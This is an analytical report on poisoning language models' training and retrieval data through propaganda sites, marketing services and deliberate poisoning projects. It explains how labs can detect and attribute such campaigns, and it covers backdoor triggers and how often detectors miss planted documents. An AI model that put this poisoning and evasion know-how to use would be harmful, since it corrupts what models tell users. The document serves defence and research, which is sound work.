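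Another Reddit community, with 46,000 followers, treats poisoning partly as a joke. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that its members spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented the death as fact. Reddit took no action against the community because it considered the posts obvious satire.

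The rabies posts had two audiences. Members presumably enjoyed reading them, and they also hoped that a machine would miss the joke. A human reviewer would have known from the absurd details that the story was false, but not that anyone hoped to fool a chatbot. The evidence for that hope is the community's stated interest in data poisoning.

### Propaganda and marketing

Companies now pay for the same kind of work that Israel did. Marketers call it generative engine optimisation, and Gizmodo describes it as related to search engine optimisation. Res sells it to businesses that want chatbots to cite them. Piro's sales page for AI Story Optimization, which Gault quotes, names two audiences, "the engine that recommends you, and the person who believes it".

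A software company that hired either firm could therefore end up with an llms.txt file, headlines phrased as questions and a large number of well-sourced articles. These features don't distinguish propaganda from marketing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on perspective.

Hidden ownership seems a more promising way to tell propaganda from marketing, though not a reliable one. A company selling software usually wants people to know its name, but its marketing campaign may still use sites that look independent. Piro, for example, offers its commercial clients publication on "trusted third-party properties we build". Propaganda doesn't always hide its sponsor, either. Hanover used the name of a think tank that doesn't exist, but disclosed its sponsor on every page.

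Accuracy doesn't separate them well either. The rabies story was false, but Hanover's reports mostly relied on real sources arranged to favour one side. Some contradicted the Israeli government. One called foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. Such disagreement could be honest research or a way to appear credible, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

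The remaining differences between propaganda and commercial promotion are the subject and the client. Reports on whether an army has committed genocide are political, unlike reports on accounting software, and they are propaganda in the ordinary sense when the client is a government. A lab can identify the subject from the text, but it needs outside records to identify the client. If the lab only wants to keep manipulated text out of its corpus, it may not need to distinguish the two, since paid praise for a product can also distort a model's answers.

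### Training or retrieval

| Case | Evidence of aim | Signs on the pages | Likely route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock Tower X | Contract and Parscale's confirmation | Few visitors | Retrieval, with training possible |
| Hanover Institute | The suppliers' line of business | High output, question headlines, llms.txt file | Retrieval so far |
| Poison Fountain | The project's public statements | Corrupted text and code offered to crawlers | Training |
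| Reddit poisoning community | Its stated interest in poisoning | Posts telling one false story | Retrieval in the reported success |
| Companies that pay for mentions | Openly advertised services | Much the same as Hanover's | Mainly retrieval |

Poison Fountain is the only one of these whose declared aim is to corrupt training data. Its method fits that aim, because broken code that nobody has asked about would do little to help someone who wanted a chatbot to cite a page soon. Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, an archive that labs use. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents there from three addresses where people were running poisoning or crawler-trapping tools.

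The other cases mostly show chatbots using new pages quickly, which points to retrieval. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a false article ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, which is far too fast for pretraining, despite the post's title. Calcalist's summary of Politico's findings says that ChatGPT and Perplexity also cited Hanover's reports within days of publication, and notes that this is different from retraining a model.

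Cleveland-Stout considers training the more serious target, because a model that has absorbed a claim can repeat it without citing a source. He may be right, but that isn't evidence of what Piro or Parscale intended. The phrase "GPT conversations" in Parscale's contract covers answers whether or not training shaped them.

Responsible Statecraft reports that Copilot and Gemini "had been successfully trained on data" from Parscale's sites, citing an investigation by Drop Site, an American news outlet. The Guardian counted 294 appearances of seven of the sites in the July index of Common Crawl, a web archive. At Olmo 3's overall survival rate of about one in eighty, roughly four of those pages would reach a finished corpus, although other snapshots could add more. Neither the sites' presence in the archive nor a chatbot's citation of them establishes that Copilot or Gemini trained on them.

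A site's instructions to crawlers might better indicate whether its text was meant for training or retrieval. Some AI companies use one crawler to gather training data and another to fetch pages for answers, and a website can admit one and refuse the other. Admitting only the training crawlers would make little sense for someone interested in retrieval, because the site would lose the chance to be cited. However, an owner could choose those settings by mistake or copy them from another site. A meaningless phrase that recurs on unrelated sites, always followed by similar text, would also point to training, since it could be the trigger for a backdoor. A lab would first have to rule out leftover template text and tracking codes.

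### How far the pages alone can go

Suppose a lab had found the Hanover reports in its corpus and knew nothing about Piro, Res or the filings. It could conclude from the repeated citations, house phrases and publication dates that one operator had produced the reports in bulk. It could reasonably say, from the headlines and the later llms.txt file, that the operator wanted search engines or AI systems to pick them up, but not that models mattered more to the operator than people did, or that training was the target.

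A hidden page that only training crawlers receive would support a much stronger conclusion, but nobody has reported one on the Israeli-funded sites. Finding more of the same signs wouldn't help much, because a single subscription to an optimisation platform may provide the file, the headlines and the page structure together.

The pages were more useful for finding people who could explain them. The stock llms.txt file named Res, and the public register listed Res's founder as Piro's subcontractor. The notice at the foot of each page led to Piro, whose advertising describes what it does to chatbots. A lab that kept only the extracted text of each article could have lost both leads, because extraction tends to drop footers and an llms.txt file is separate from the article. The Guardian saved a copy of the stock file on 13 August, and the site no longer mentions Res.

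## How weak signals combine into a finding

A cluster of similar articles, a shared analytics account or a stock llms.txt file is rarely conclusive alone. A lab will usually have several clues like these, each with an innocent explanation, and will have to work out how much they prove together. Forensic scientists and computer-security researchers have the same problem and have documented several ways people combine evidence incorrectly. One is to forget the base rate, which here means how common campaign material is to begin with.

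### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 200 of the 1,000,000 domains in a corpus belong to a campaign. A detector finds 80% of those 200 and wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest. If the campaign is quieter, finding the same 80% means wrongly flagging 16.6% of the rest. These rates come from Antonakaki and Ioannidis's study of Telegram channels and are only illustrative, since rates for web domains could be very different.

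| | Loud campaign | Quiet campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign domains flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Ordinary domains flagged | 2,999 | 165,967 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 0.1% |

Ordinary domains outnumber campaign domains by about 5,000 to one, so a false-positive rate of 0.3% wrongly flags about 15 ordinary domains for every campaign domain that exists. The figure of 200 campaign domains is a guess. If the campaign had only 20, about 0.5% of the flags in the first column would be correct.

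Computer-security researchers have also faced this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one ordinary entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms if too many were false.

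Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still don't appreciate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They only later traced these to the base rate, and they still preferred having analysts sift through false alarms to missing real attacks. A lab's analysts could sift through 3,159 flagged domains, but not 166,000.

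### What a second signal must add

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there was a campaign than if there was none. For the detector in the first column, it is 80% ÷ 0.3%, or about 267. To use it, the lab multiplies the odds it started with by the ratio:

- The starting odds that a domain belongs to the campaign are 200 to 999,800, or about 1 to 5,000.
- After the alarm, they are 267 to 5,000, or about 1 to 19. This is the 5% in the table.
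- For 95% confidence, the odds have to be 19 to 1.

A second signal therefore needs a ratio of about 356. For example, it might appear on 80% of campaign domains and only 0.22% of ordinary ones. Of the 3,159 flagged domains, it would keep 128 campaign domains and about seven ordinary ones. Because a domain now has to show both signals, the lab would miss 72 of the 200 campaign domains instead of 40. Replacing the second signal with two signals that have ratios of 19 each would raise the odds about as much.

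In the quiet case, the detector's ratio is only 4.8, so the second signal would need a ratio of about 19,700. A single signal probably can't reach that. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), describes a ratio above 1,000 as unlikely for a single observation unless a relevant, high-quality dataset supports it.

The best second signal is often of a different kind from the first. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) discuss medical staff suspected of murdering patients, where investigators often can't be sure that anyone committed a crime. The researchers put the starting odds that any one practitioner is a murderer at about one in millions, so even a cluster of deaths that is a million times more probable if the practitioner is a murderer may not be enough to establish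 guilt. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, came under suspicion because unusually many of his patients died. Police investigated in 1998 and found too little evidence to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and that he had falsified medical records. A high death rate can have many innocent causes, but few of them would also explain the altered wills.

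### When two signals have one cause

Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that ordinary domains that trip one detector are no more likely than other ordinary domains to trip the next.

Suppose the second signal is timing, and only 0.22% of all ordinary domains publish in step with one another. The lab might conclude that it has its ratio of 356. But the text detector will have flagged many of the 2,999 ordinary domains because they rewrite reports from the same news agency, so they will also publish soon after the agency does. If 40% of the 2,999 publish in step, 128 campaign domains and 1,200 ordinary ones will remain after the second signal is applied. The lab would report 95% confidence that a remaining domain belongs to the campaign, when the correct figure is about 10%.

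At Sally Clark's trial in England for killing her two babies, a medical witness used this kind of calculation to put the chance that both had died naturally at 1 in 73 million. The Royal Statistical Society objected in its *Statement regarding statistical issues in the Sally Clark case* (2001) that nobody had shown the deaths to be independent. A family may have genetic or environmental risks that make a second death much more likely after a first.

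Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much evidence repeated reports provide when they share a source. In their set-up, each report is right 65% of the time, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 65 ÷ 35, or about 1.9. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The correlation measures how strongly the three reports tend to be right or wrong together.

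| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes much of the value of the extra ones. By a related formula for measurements with normally distributed errors, *k* reports with correlation *ρ* are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

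One remedy is to treat linked clues as a single joint clue, as *A defense of Columbo* (2010) recommends for criminal evidence. In the example above, the lab would count the domains that show both similar text and similar timing. About 0.12% of ordinary domains do, compared with 64% of campaign domains, so the joint ratio is about 530. Multiplying the separate ratios would have given 95,000.

Shao and colleagues found that telling a language model to count each source once when weighing evidence can make its estimates worse. When reports from one source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 test cases and moved further from the correct probability, because the rule made them discard real evidence. GPT-6 Luna often failed to follow it, yet its answers improved. A lab would do better to measure how far the reports' errors depend on each other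 and calculate the probability directly.

### When analysts choose the topic afterwards

The sum also fails if analysts notice a striking cluster, define the topic to fit it, and then calculate how unlikely it is. In an example from Green and colleagues, 1,000 events fall at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more is under 1%, but the chance that some day does is over 93%. Similarly, if a lab scans 10,000 topics for clusters tight enough that chance produces them in only one topic in 1,000, it should expect to find about ten even if nobody has planted anything.

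Small choices about boundaries can have the same effect. Foster, Lavery and colleagues (2026) warn American health departments in *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* that changing the area under study can accidentally create or hide a cancer cluster, and that the choice of dates also changes the count. An analyst of web text can move more boundaries, including the subject, dates, languages and similarity threshold.

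The case against Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse convicted of murdering patients, involved several of these errors. A witness multiplied figures from three hospitals and put the probability of so many deaths during her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians objected to the multiplication, the oversimplified model and the biased way investigators had collected the incidents. The true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted her in 2010.

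A lab can avoid the problem by writing down its topics and thresholds before it searches. If the cluster turned up unexpectedly, the lab can still treat it as a lead, settle the definition, and test it on pages nobody has looked at yet, such as those from the next crawl.

### An invented investigation

The following case and its ratios are invented. In May, a detector that compares the meaning of texts flags 40 websites whose articles accuse a small relief group of selling donated medicine. No two articles share a sentence.

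Before looking further, the lead investigator writes down the rival explanations. The sites may belong to a campaign, or their operators may be rewriting one agency report, filling pages to sell advertising, or supporting a protest against the group. If the investigator leaves out an explanation, evidence against coincidence looks like evidence of guilt. Green and colleagues describe a cluster of baby deaths in Toronto that investigators linked to a nurse, until it emerged that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible.

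**Starting odds.** Of the last 100 clusters that set off this detector, the lab found that 60 were syndication, 30 were content farms, eight were activism and two were campaigns. The odds of a campaign rather than syndication therefore start at 2 to 60, or 1 to 30. The detector flagged all 100 clusters for similar text, so these odds already account for that similarity and the analysts must not count it again.

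For the text evidence, a colleague who has not read the articles chooses 20 control topics, all other aid groups of similar size with similar amounts of coverage in the same languages and months. Some have also had scandals. The analysts then examine pages from the June crawl, which nobody had seen when the alarm went off. The 40 sites agree about the relief group far more than other sites do, but they agree no more than other sites about the controls. Sites that rewrote stories from the same news agency or chased popular stories would probably agree about the controls too, but activists might not, because they care about one subject. The number of controls limits the strength of this evidence. An ordinary topic has a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first among 21, so the likelihood ratio can't be much more than 21, and the lab uses a ratio of 10.

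**Origin.** Another analyst receives the 40 suspect domains mixed with 40 others, without being told which are which. The analyst finds that 31 of the suspect domains were registered in the same week and share an analytics account. The lab counts these two facts as one clue, because a single web designer could be responsible for both. The other nine sites are older and have no visible connection to the rest, so they may simply have picked up the story.

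The analysts work separately so that the same suspicion isn't counted twice. Green and colleagues warn that a pathologist who knows a nurse is under suspicion may be more likely to call an ambiguous death a homicide. A court that then hears both the suspicion and the pathologist's opinion counts the suspicion twice. Similarly, an analyst who knew about the similar articles might be more likely to read ambiguous registration records as evidence of targeting.

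**Effect on the model.** A third team trains one small model without the articles and another without a random set of articles about aid groups. Removing the articles lowers acceptance of the accusation from 22% to 12%, while removing the random set leaves it at 22%. The articles therefore affected a small model's answers, but like a high influence score, this result doesn't change the odds of a campaign, because honest articles can affect a model too.

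**Evidence against a campaign.** The team lists what it would expect to find if each rival explanation were right, then looks for it. A content farm should carry advertising, but none of the 31 sites does. If activists wrote the sites, there should be signs of a protest, and a petition against the group had been circulating since February. But real activists should also have left traces elsewhere, and the named authors on 26 of the sites have left none.

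Each ratio in the table compares a campaign with the explanation at the top of the column. A ratio below one favours the rival.

| Evidence | Syndication | Content farm | Activism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting odds of a campaign | 1 to 30 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 4 |
| Agreement on this topic but not the controls | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Shared registration week and analytics account | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| No advertising | 1 | 5 | 1 |
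| Earlier petition | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Authors with no other trace | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Final odds of a campaign | 83 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Syndication is 0.01 times as likely as a campaign, a content farm 0.15 times and activism 0.06 times. If these four explanations are the only possible ones, the probability of a campaign is 1 ÷ 1.22, or 82%. Most of the remaining probability is on the content farm, so the team should next find out whether the operator has some other way of making money from the sites. More evidence against syndication would barely change the result.

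The result is sensitive to mistakes. If the analysts had counted the text alarm a second time, with its ratio of 267, they would have reported 99.9%. The starting odds are also uncertain because they are based on only two past campaigns. The result would be 69% with one campaign in the record and 90% with four.

### Writing it down

Forensic experts normally report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. A lab has no court, so it has to choose the starting odds itself. It should report them separately from the likelihood ratio, so that a reader who thinks campaigns are rarer can recalculate the final odds.

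The lab should also avoid false precision. Where data are limited, the Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to give only the order of magnitude of a likelihood ratio, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". If a ratio comes from experience alone, they have to say so. Most of a lab's ratios would rest on limited data or on experience alone. The Regulator also warns against calling findings "consistent with" an explanation when they may be just as consistent with another. That warning concerns cases where nobody has offered an alternative account, but it also fits suspected campaigns, because almost everything about a content farm is consistent with a campaign.

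The finding in this case might read:

> We think it likely (about 80%, plausibly 70% to 90%) that one operator planted the articles on 31 of these sites for a common purpose. The main alternative explanation is a content farm. We assumed that about one in 50 such alarms comes from a campaign, and we set several of our likelihood ratios by judgement. In a test on small models, removing the articles reduced acceptance of the accusation from 22% to 12%. We have not established that the operator meant to influence language models, and we did not investigate who paid for the sites.

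### Measuring what the lab misses

All of these sums need a detection rate, and a lab can't get one from real campaigns because it doesn't know how many it has missed. It can measure the rate by planting harmless campaigns of its own:

1. Make a test copy of part of the raw crawl, and keep it away from any model that the lab will release.
2. Write campaigns about invented people and organisations, varying their size, language and style. List the planted documents in a separate file, so that the detector can't read the marks.
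3. Add them before text extraction and filtering, on many kinds of page. Graf and colleagues note that earlier poisoning studies concentrated on a few sources, such as Wikipedia.
4. Have the usual analysts search the copy without knowing how many campaigns it contains, or whether it contains any.
5. Compare what they found with the list, then delete the copy.

The surrounding pages should be real, because a machine-written background made every detector fail in Antonakaki and Ioannidis' experiments. The fourth step follows forensic practice, where the Forensic Science Regulator recommends testing experts without their knowledge if possible, though it accepts that such tests are hard to arrange.

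To estimate how often analysts miss a campaign, the lab should count planted campaigns rather than documents, because documents from one campaign tend to be found or missed together. This makes the sample smaller and the estimate rough. If analysts find all of 20 planted campaigns, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Published examples are scarce. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put 60,000 marked documents, 0.01% of the total, into a pretraining corpus. Some had trigger phrases and others described fictional science, for planned experiments on poisoning and on how models take up beliefs. Those experiments were not run for the paper, but the documents are still in the released corpus, which comes with a list of the test conditions. Anyone who uses that corpus without removing these documents will train on them too, which is a good reason to run such tests on a separate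 copy.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three kinds of anomaly detector on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones, with each detector set to flag 2% of the data. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. This was fine-tuning data with a far higher share of poison than a pretraining corpus would have.

Other researchers test whether marked documents leave a trace in the trained model. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) found that the trace grew stronger as the share of marked documents rose, and that it was clear in large models when 1% of documents were marked. In Olmo 3's final mix, 1% would be over 31 million documents, so this result is weak evidence that the test would detect a campaign of a few hundred.

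A test can also be too easy. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied filters that screen pages for chatbots and found that the planted documents in many evaluations shared an accidental feature that made them easy to spot. When they removed one such feature and changed nothing else, one published filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. A lab should therefore have several people write its test campaigns, and check whether a trivial feature, such as length, is enough to identify the planted documents.

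Kumar and Sahaym also show why the lab should report the miss rate at the threshold it uses. In one test, a detector had a respectable AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its working threshold. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

The miss rate also determines how strongly a clean result counts against a campaign. If a detector finds 80% of campaigns of a certain kind and rarely gives false alarms, finding nothing cuts the odds of such a campaign to about a fifth of what they were. If it finds only 10%, as it well might with quiet campaigns, finding nothing lowers the odds by about a tenth.

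## Whether a lab could name a state sponsor

In the invented relief-group case, the lab concluded that one operator had probably planted the articles, but it made no claim about who paid. A lab can learn little about the sponsor from the articles, because a ministry, a contractor, a political party or an enthusiast could all publish the same text. When investigators have identified sponsors, they have nearly always relied on leaked files, registration records, account data or legal filings.

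### From one operator to a state

Public statements about campaigns often run several claims together. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, complain that undefined terms such as "Kremlin-backed" create confusion about how far a government was involved. A lab could make at least five different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
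| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator runs the sites | Shared accounts, servers and registration patterns | Similar articles |
| A named company built or runs them | Company records, contracts, a host's customer files | A logo that anyone could copy |
| The content is state-aligned | A systematic comparison with the government's positions | A few matching articles |
| The work is state-funded | Contracts, payments, legal disclosures | Government work elsewhere on the company's client list |
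| The work is state-directed | Instructions or approvals from officials | Funding alone |

"State-aligned" describes the text and does not imply any connection with the state. A retired teacher who shares Moscow's view of the war may write state-aligned posts. A government may also fund a broadcaster without choosing its stories, or give orders to a company that a businessman funds. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm allegedly owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, did not belong to the Russian government, although it probably acted on the government's behalf or instructions. Pamment and Smith point out that this arrangement allowed Vladimir Putin to distance himself from the agency.

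A lab does not need to settle whether a state is legally responsible. *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (Opinio Juris, 2025) separates that question from technical attribution, which means gathering evidence to identify who did something. In international law, a private company's conduct generally counts as a state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, so proof that the state paid the company may not be enough.

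### Two frameworks for attribution

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide an investigation into three levels. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to reconstruct the attack and form competing hypotheses about the attacker. At the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at each level, because an analyst can check a fact about a server but has to infer a motive. In the relief-group case, the lab could be sure that 31 sites share an analytics account, fairly confident that one operator planted the articles, and unable to say which government, if any, wanted them.

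Investigators can reduce the uncertainty by drawing on more kinds of sources, which Rid and Buchanan call widening the aperture. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into computers at the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Military analysts started with the digital traces, then added intercepted signals and human sources. They also checked overhead images of suspect buildings for recently installed communications equipment. These other sources allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

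A private company can sometimes identify a state sponsor. In 2014, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to link a hacker's username to a named man. The man's online photo albums showed military hats and an office building, which the researcher matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they report that two other security firms were more sceptical of research into online personas. The investigation depended on photographs the man had posted himself, and a lab can't count on finding similar evidence.

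Pamment and Smith argue that influence operations are harder to attribute than break-ins, because planted material mixes with what real people think. In 2018, for example, Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to organise a demonstration, but hundreds of real people had already signed up to attend. Their framework sorts evidence by its type and by who can see it:

| | Open sources | Private company data | Classified sources |
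| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Domain ownership, server addresses, economic ties | A platform's internal account records | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Patterns of posting, sharing and linking | The same, including closed accounts and groups | The same, with communications and financial trails |
| Contextual | Content, language, politics, who benefits | The same, with data on earlier takedowns | The same, with secret political assessments |

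They add a legal and ethical assessment, in which an organisation considers whether blaming someone is proportionate and what might follow.

A lab's private crawl logs and checkpoints describe pages and models, not publishers, so a lab trying to identify a state sponsor is in much the same weak position as a researcher who uses open sources. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. Leaving aside openly declared state media, attributions that researchers made from open sources alone were 10% of the total.

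Social media companies have far better data than an AI lab would, but even they name intermediaries more often than governments. In a database of their takedowns, public relations and marketing firms accounted for about 21% of the attributed operations and governments for 7%. Many of those firms were probably working for clients. According to Pamment and Smith, only evidence from outside the platforms, such as financial trails or private communications, could confirm who the clients were.

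### The company behind the Pravda sites

VIGINUM's investigation of the Pravda network identified a company but not a sponsor. The network's text contributed little to this finding. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column", probably because it was machine-translated from Russian, and some videos for French and German audiences still had Russian titles. VIGINUM inferred from such errors only that a Russian or at least Russian-speaking actor was involved, a description that fits people in many countries.

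Old copies of the sites were much more useful. In the second part of its report, VIGINUM found archived pages whose footers credited a company called TigerWeb with "development and technical support". Older copies, from 2014, gave an email address belonging to Yevgeny Shevchenko, the head of TigerWeb. Company records place TigerWeb in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's own website also had a page about one of the network's news sites. Somebody later removed the TigerWeb logo and replaced the email address, so a lab that looked only at recent captures would have missed both.

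DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) confirmed TigerWeb's connection to the network. DFRLab found the TigerWeb logo on archived pages of two of the sites. It also found a review on a Russian ratings website by a customer who said they had ordered a news aggregator for Crimea. The review suggests that TigerWeb built at least one site for a client, although companies sometimes write their own reviews.

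VIGINUM then looked for signs of who that client might be. It noted many technical similarities with Inforos, a network of websites that the United States believes is run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Automated accounts from the Doppelgänger operation had shared six Pravda links, and Shevchenko had spent a year at a company under Crimea's information ministry. None of these links is evidence of a payment or an instruction.

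Some of this evidence may also have ordinary explanations. Both networks created few sites between late 2013 and late 2018, which might suggest common management. But VIGINUM itself suggests that the Pravda sites' pause came from Shevchenko's change of job and the launch of TigerWeb. The job explains only one of the five years, so neither explanation is fully satisfying. The agency treated the link to Inforos as a hypothesis and wrote that TigerWeb might be serving an operator "whose identity is not known at this stage".

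A day after VIGINUM published this, France's *Statements made by the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs Spokesperson* (2024) described TigerWeb as a possible service provider for "Russian influence operators". VIGINUM had not identified TigerWeb's client, and the ministry cited no new evidence that the client was Russian. The EU has also sanctioned TigerWeb as the company that operates the network, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists.

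The French authorities could act without identifying the client. Under the decree that governs VIGINUM's work, foreign digital interference can come from a state, a body close to one, or a foreign actor with no official role, so TigerWeb's involvement was enough to meet that part of the definition. A lab can similarly define the behaviour it will act on without reference to a government.

### The Social Design Agency files

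Much better evidence of state direction comes from the 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency in Moscow. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says the files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites. The Fact Investigation Platform, an Armenian outlet that reported on some of the files first, thought they most likely came from a hack, according to armenia.co.il's *Kremlin hybrid campaigns against Armenia and European countries*.

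According to Bloomberg, one planning document on Germany, dated 15 January, reported that 200,000 web pages had been created. It set monthly goals of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms, but didn't name the websites. An earlier account by the German news site T-Online, summarised in osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, gives monthly figures of 500 articles edited by hand and 200 optimised for search. It also describes the 200,000 pages as the project's intended size, with the servers running but the websites still in preparation. The two outlets may have read different drafts. Either way, a lab can't assume that there are 200,000 pages to find.

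The word "train" is also ambiguous. The agency can't train ChatGPT, so it presumably meant publishing pages that a developer might collect for training or that a chatbot might retrieve. Retrieval fits a monthly target better because it works much faster than training. The agency may also have used the word loosely to impress whoever was paying.

European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine because their content and style resembled agency documents that the US Justice Department and European media had disclosed in 2024. Most of the files don't carry the agency's logo, however. Thomas Rid told T-Online that he assumed the leak was genuine. Germany's domestic intelligence service was still assessing it.

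Bloomberg also ran a check that relied less on judgement. Screenshots of the operation's publishing software showed 42 websites, and historical internet address records confirmed that all of them had existed. Almost all had used one Russian server address, which also appears in the files. That would have been hard to forge. But the check supports the screenshots more than the German plan, and someone who stole genuine files could have altered a few before leaking them.

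If the messages in the chats are genuine, they are evidence that Kremlin officials approved some of the agency's work as well as paying for it. Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official whom the EU had already sanctioned for working with the agency, appears in a managerial role and discusses funding and approvals. In July 2024 she wrote that they were still waiting for a "go-ahead from SVK", which Bloomberg takes to mean Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. But this message concerns unspecified applications and dates from about 18 months before the German plan, so it isn't evidence that anyone in the Kremlin approved an attempt to train AI platforms.

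**Did the agency carry out its plans?** JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* reports that the files cover both completed and planned campaigns. Bloomberg found traces of a plan to host a Wikipedia-style site about Armenia in Turkey, to hide that Russians ran it. Three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia existed, with pages copied from Wikipedia. One used a hosting company with an office in Turkey, and websites run by a group that worked with the agency credited images to it. The sites match the plan well, but they date from January and the proposal's metadata give 14 April, so the file may be a later version or describe a different stage of the project. The sites' internet provider suspended them on 9 June.

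The reporting on the leak contains no evidence that the operation changed any model. The agency measured its own success on social media. For example, it credited a false story about Volodymyr Zelenskiy buying flats in Dubai with 86 million views, 10 million of them from posts by 19 "project contractors". These are a contractor's figures about its own work, and social media views don't measure any effect on training. A lab could at least check whether the pages reached it by searching its raw crawl, rejected pages and final corpus for the three Armenian sites, and for the other 42 if it can get the list.

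### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI identified another operation from its own account data. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian, used virtual private networks to get around OpenAI's block on Russia, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia" and banned them.

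A lab would have learned little about the institute's operators from its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author. One came from Cambridge University Press, so a lab that traced its wording would have found the publisher rather than the operators. One good textual clue was a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call the coalition the traffic-light coalition. The phrase suggests a machine translation from a Slavic language, but it doesn't identify a country, let alone a client.

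OpenAI named no state sponsor. It found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in submitting articles, but said it couldn't determine how they were connected with the operators in Russia. They might have taken part knowingly, or they might have believed the institute was genuine. According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute strongly rejected a report in *Le Monde* based on OpenAI's findings. The denial doesn't explain the institute's list of experts. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the list included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

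OpenAI had this evidence only because the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts. Its models hadn't generated the website's articles. If the operators had written the posts themselves, OpenAI would have had only the copied articles that everyone else could see, and could probably have said only that the site misattributed other people's work.

### Contractors, sympathisers and imitators

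When a state runs a campaign through a contractor, the traces may lead only to the contractor. In the Hanover Institute's case, the contractor had to disclose that its client was the Israeli government. Where no law requires such disclosure, investigators may identify the contractor but not the client. They may also be unsure which contractor did what. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns against Armenia attributed to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation that Microsoft considers a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. The leaked files contain the Social Design Agency's assessments of how well Storm-1516's stories spread. That could mean the agency helped run the operation, or that it monitored another contractor's work for the same client.

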